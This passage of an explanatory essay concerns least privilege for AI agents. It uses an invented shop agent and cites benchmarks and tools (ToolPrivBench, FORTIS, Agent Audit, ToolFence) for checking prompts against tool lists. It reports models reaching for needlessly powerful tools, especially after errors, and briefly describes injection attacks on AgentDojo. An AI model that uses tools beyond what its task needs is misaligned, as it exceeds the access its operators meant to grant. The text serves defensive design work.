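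That reason is weaker for a phrase like "and related tasks", which may hardly change what the agent does. The rule about naming an action and an object should catch such phrases, and a colleague who reviews changes to the prompt and the tool list together can catch others. Neither the rule nor the review will stop a developer who wants the extra access and is willing to write a plausible reason for it. App stores have the same problem with written justifications.

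Checking one agent at a time can also miss risks created by agents working together. Suppose the shop has a second agent that sends every draft it finds in the staff folder. Each agent's tools are consistent with its own prompt, but the two agents together can turn a customer's message into an outgoing email that nobody has read.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations at the design stage. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if they can communicate directly. To decide which arrows matter, Parisel calculates a distance between the resources involved:

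distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit in the organisation's hierarchy that contains both resources. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 2. Two resources of the lowest sensitivity are 0.5 apart if only the whole company contains both (D = 0), and 0.125 apart if they belong to the same department (D = 1). For two agents that share a resource, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. It keeps the arrow if that distance reaches a threshold the company chooses.

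An agent's effective autonomy then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The support agent's would include sending email if the arrow passes the threshold. Parisel's method identifies arrangements that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't establish that an agent could carry out the harmful sequence.

### Leaving the tool and forbidding its use

The shop's developer might leave the refund tool connected and write "Never issue refunds" in the system prompt. This is a strong reason to remove the tool, because the prompt forbids the only thing it does. A checker that only matches keywords would miss the conflict, because it would find the word "refunds" and conclude that the prompt accounts for the tool. A conditional ban, such as no refunds above £30, does account for the tool, but the condition belongs in the tool's code too.

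The ban would matter less if agents reliably avoided tools they didn't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. An agent fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

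Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made models more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably make it less likely to choose needlessly powerful tools. For one small Qwen model, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Choosing too powerful a tool for a harmless task therefore seems to be a different fault from agreeing to do harm.

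Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models to see whether better information would help. In one condition, each tool's description ended with a label giving its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In another, the system prompt told the agent to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using a stronger one. A third condition combined the two. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

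| Text given to the agent | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by 19.3 points, or half. Labels in the same format that gave response times did not reduce it, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. But the agent still used a powerful tool in almost as many tasks as before. It often tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then moved to a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

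Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of the tasks. Removing those tools would have reduced the figure to zero and left every task possible. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on skills for email, shopping and files. In the first part, a model had to choose the least powerful skill that could handle a request, and failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% over 600 requests. In the second part, which is closer to the shop's problem, the model received one skill's full document, including its limits, along with every tool in the domain. It had to choose tools for a request without exceeding the skill's scope. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6% over 1,543 requests, and reached 96.0% in a setting designed to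 test the skill's written limits.

The FORTIS figures need careful interpretation. The second part counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, so an unnecessary but harmless lookup is a failure. Empty or unreadable answers also count as failures and account for 14.6 of GPT-5.5's 62.5 points. The prompts also didn't tell the models to prefer less powerful tools.

Both benchmarks deliberately include surplus tools, so their results can't show how often real agents have such tools or how much harm follows. The results do show that agents often use surplus tools for ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. For the shop, deleting the refund tool is much safer than telling the agent not to use it.

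### How near existing work comes

Surapani and colleagues list "capability-intent mismatch", a term they credit to earlier work by Goel, among the recurring risks of agents. Barke and Murali propose a check for it called "cross-artifact consistency", one of the analyses they list to run before an agent starts. It tests whether the prompt, tools and policies fit together or leave gaps that allow unsafe actions. They propose the check as part of a research agenda and don't report a trial of it.

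*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that already does part of this check by scanning an agent's Python code and configuration files for security faults. Five of its 57 rules concern privilege, including one on running other programs without a sandbox. Other rules cover MCP server configuration, such as overly broad access to files. The program scans about 22,000 lines in under a second, and a team can set it to block a release when it finds a serious fault.

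Agent Audit's developers tested it on a small benchmark they built from 22 samples. It found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities (95% recall) and raised six false alarms (87% precision). One of the two vulnerabilities it missed was a background process with excessive privileges. The developers attribute this miss to a rule they hadn't implemented, although their paper lists the same rule among its five privilege rules.

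Agent Audit would probably flag the shop agent's shell if it ran outside a sandbox. It would probably not flag the refund tool if the code were sound, because none of the rules in the paper compares a tool with the agent's purpose. It does examine how a program assembles its prompts, but only to find places where untrusted text could get in.

All six false alarms came from the rules for MCP configuration, which flagged safe setups. These rules don't take the agent's purpose into account, so some false alarms are likely. Broad file access is a fault in an agent that answers questions about orders, but an agent that organises documents may need it. Comparing the configuration with the system prompt might remove some of these false alarms and also find new faults.

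ToolFence automates the first step of the shop example, which is working out what each tool can do. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the tools' descriptions and input formats. It assigns each tool an effect, such as reading, communicating, moving money or deleting, and marks sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment. Its instructions prohibit inferring risk from words in a tool's name. It should label order lookup as reading and issue refund as financial.

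ToolFence then compares these effects with the user's request while the agent is running. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 2 percentage points. These results support checking tool calls against a request, but they don't measure whether the model labelled the tools correctly.

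Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft labels for the class and cost of 3,264 tools, based on their names and descriptions, and for the subject area and type of risk in each task. An independent rater judged 150 of the tools without seeing those labels and agreed with the model on the class for 82%. If the rater was right and errors were independent, a model with this accuracy would label all six of the shop's tools correctly only about 30% of the time. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model chose "write" where the rater chose "administer". Such errors are worse for a release check than the reverse, because understating a tool's power makes the tool easier to explain.

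The remaining step is to decide whether a system prompt explains an agent's tools, and no one in these studies measured how often a checker gets this right. To measure it, researchers would need real prompts with their tool lists, and people to judge every pair, or at least a random sample that includes pairs the checker passed. Adding a surplus tool to a clean agent would be an easier way to make test cases. But DCIChecker's simplest prompt did far better on faults the researchers had planted than on real ones, so tests with planted tools might overstate a checker's accuracy.

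### When both sides come from the same text

The shop's developer could ask a language model to read the prompt, work out what the agent should be allowed to do, and compare that with the agent's tools. This can save work, but only if the two sides of the comparison are independent.

Suppose the developer gives a coding assistant the list of six tools and asks it to write the system prompt. The assistant writes a sentence for each tool, including one about using the shell for technical problems. A checker then finds an explanation for every tool, but this doesn't show that the agent needs them. The check has the same weakness if one model derives a list of permissions from the prompt and a second model compares the list with that prompt. Both models may treat "handle returns" as a reason to pay refunds, in which case the second model won't catch the first one's mistake.

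Incomplete tool descriptions cause a similar problem. If a lookup tool also sends each order to an outside company but its description omits this, a model that labels tools from their descriptions will label it "read". The tool will then pass a comparison between that label and the prompt. DCIChecker found undeclared effects like this in public MCP tools.

ToolFence avoids this circularity in several ways. The model that plans the agent's permissions receives the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but not descriptions supplied by third parties. If it proposes an effect for a tool, the surrounding program replaces the proposal with the effect from the reviewed list. The model must also quote words from the user's request to support each action that changes something, and the program checks that those words appear in the request. A release check could similarly accept an explanation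 only if the model can quote it from the system prompt.

These measures still partly depend on text. In one test, ToolFence wrongly allowed five of the 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a single task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence correctly found the number in the request but had no way to detect that the request was wrong. Li and colleagues call this an inherent limit of checking where a value came from.

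For the shop, the most reliable approach is to take the description of the agent's job and the list of its capabilities from different sources. The developer, or whoever commissioned the agent, writes down its job before choosing any tools. The list of capabilities comes from the tools' code and the access rights of the accounts they use. A language model can draft both, provided that a person corrects the list of capabilities. Once reviewed, the entry for the refund tool can be reused for every agent that has the tool, until the tool's code or access changes.

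### How many warnings would be right

Suppose a company runs the check on 1,000 agents with six tools each, which makes 6,000 pairs of a prompt and a tool. In this invented case, the prompt fails to explain the tool in 5% of the pairs. The checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

right flags = 6,000 × 5% × 90% = 270

wrong flags = 6,000 × 95% × 5% = 285

share of flags that are right = 270 ÷ (270 + 285) ≈ 49%

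Slightly more than half of the warnings would be wrong, even though the checker judges about 95% of all pairs correctly. It would also miss 30 unexplained tools. Catching all 30 would raise the share of correct warnings only to 51%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. A team building such a checker should therefore reduce false alarms first.

The share of flags that are right also depends on when the check runs. First drafts probably contain more forgotten tools and missing sentences than finished agents do. If 20% of the pairs were unexplained, the same checker would raise 1,080 right flags and 240 wrong ones, so 82% would be right. As with WHYPER, that share would fall as developers fixed the faults the checker found.

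A warning that is right half the time is still useful if it can be checked quickly. An app store's reviewer has to investigate a stranger's app, but the shop's developer can usually explain right away why the agent has a refund tool. The 555 warnings in the example come to about one for every two agents. At that rate, the checker can reasonably advise developers but shouldn't block releases on its own.

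Developers would find repeated false alarms harder to tolerate. Agent Audit can compare a scan with an earlier one, so developers don't have to deal with every old finding again. A checker for prompts and tools could work the same way. The developer would dismiss a warning once, store the reason with the code, and see the warning again only if the prompt, the tool or its access changed. In the shop's case, raising the refund limit from £30 to £300 would bring the warning back, even though the prompt still mentioned refunds.
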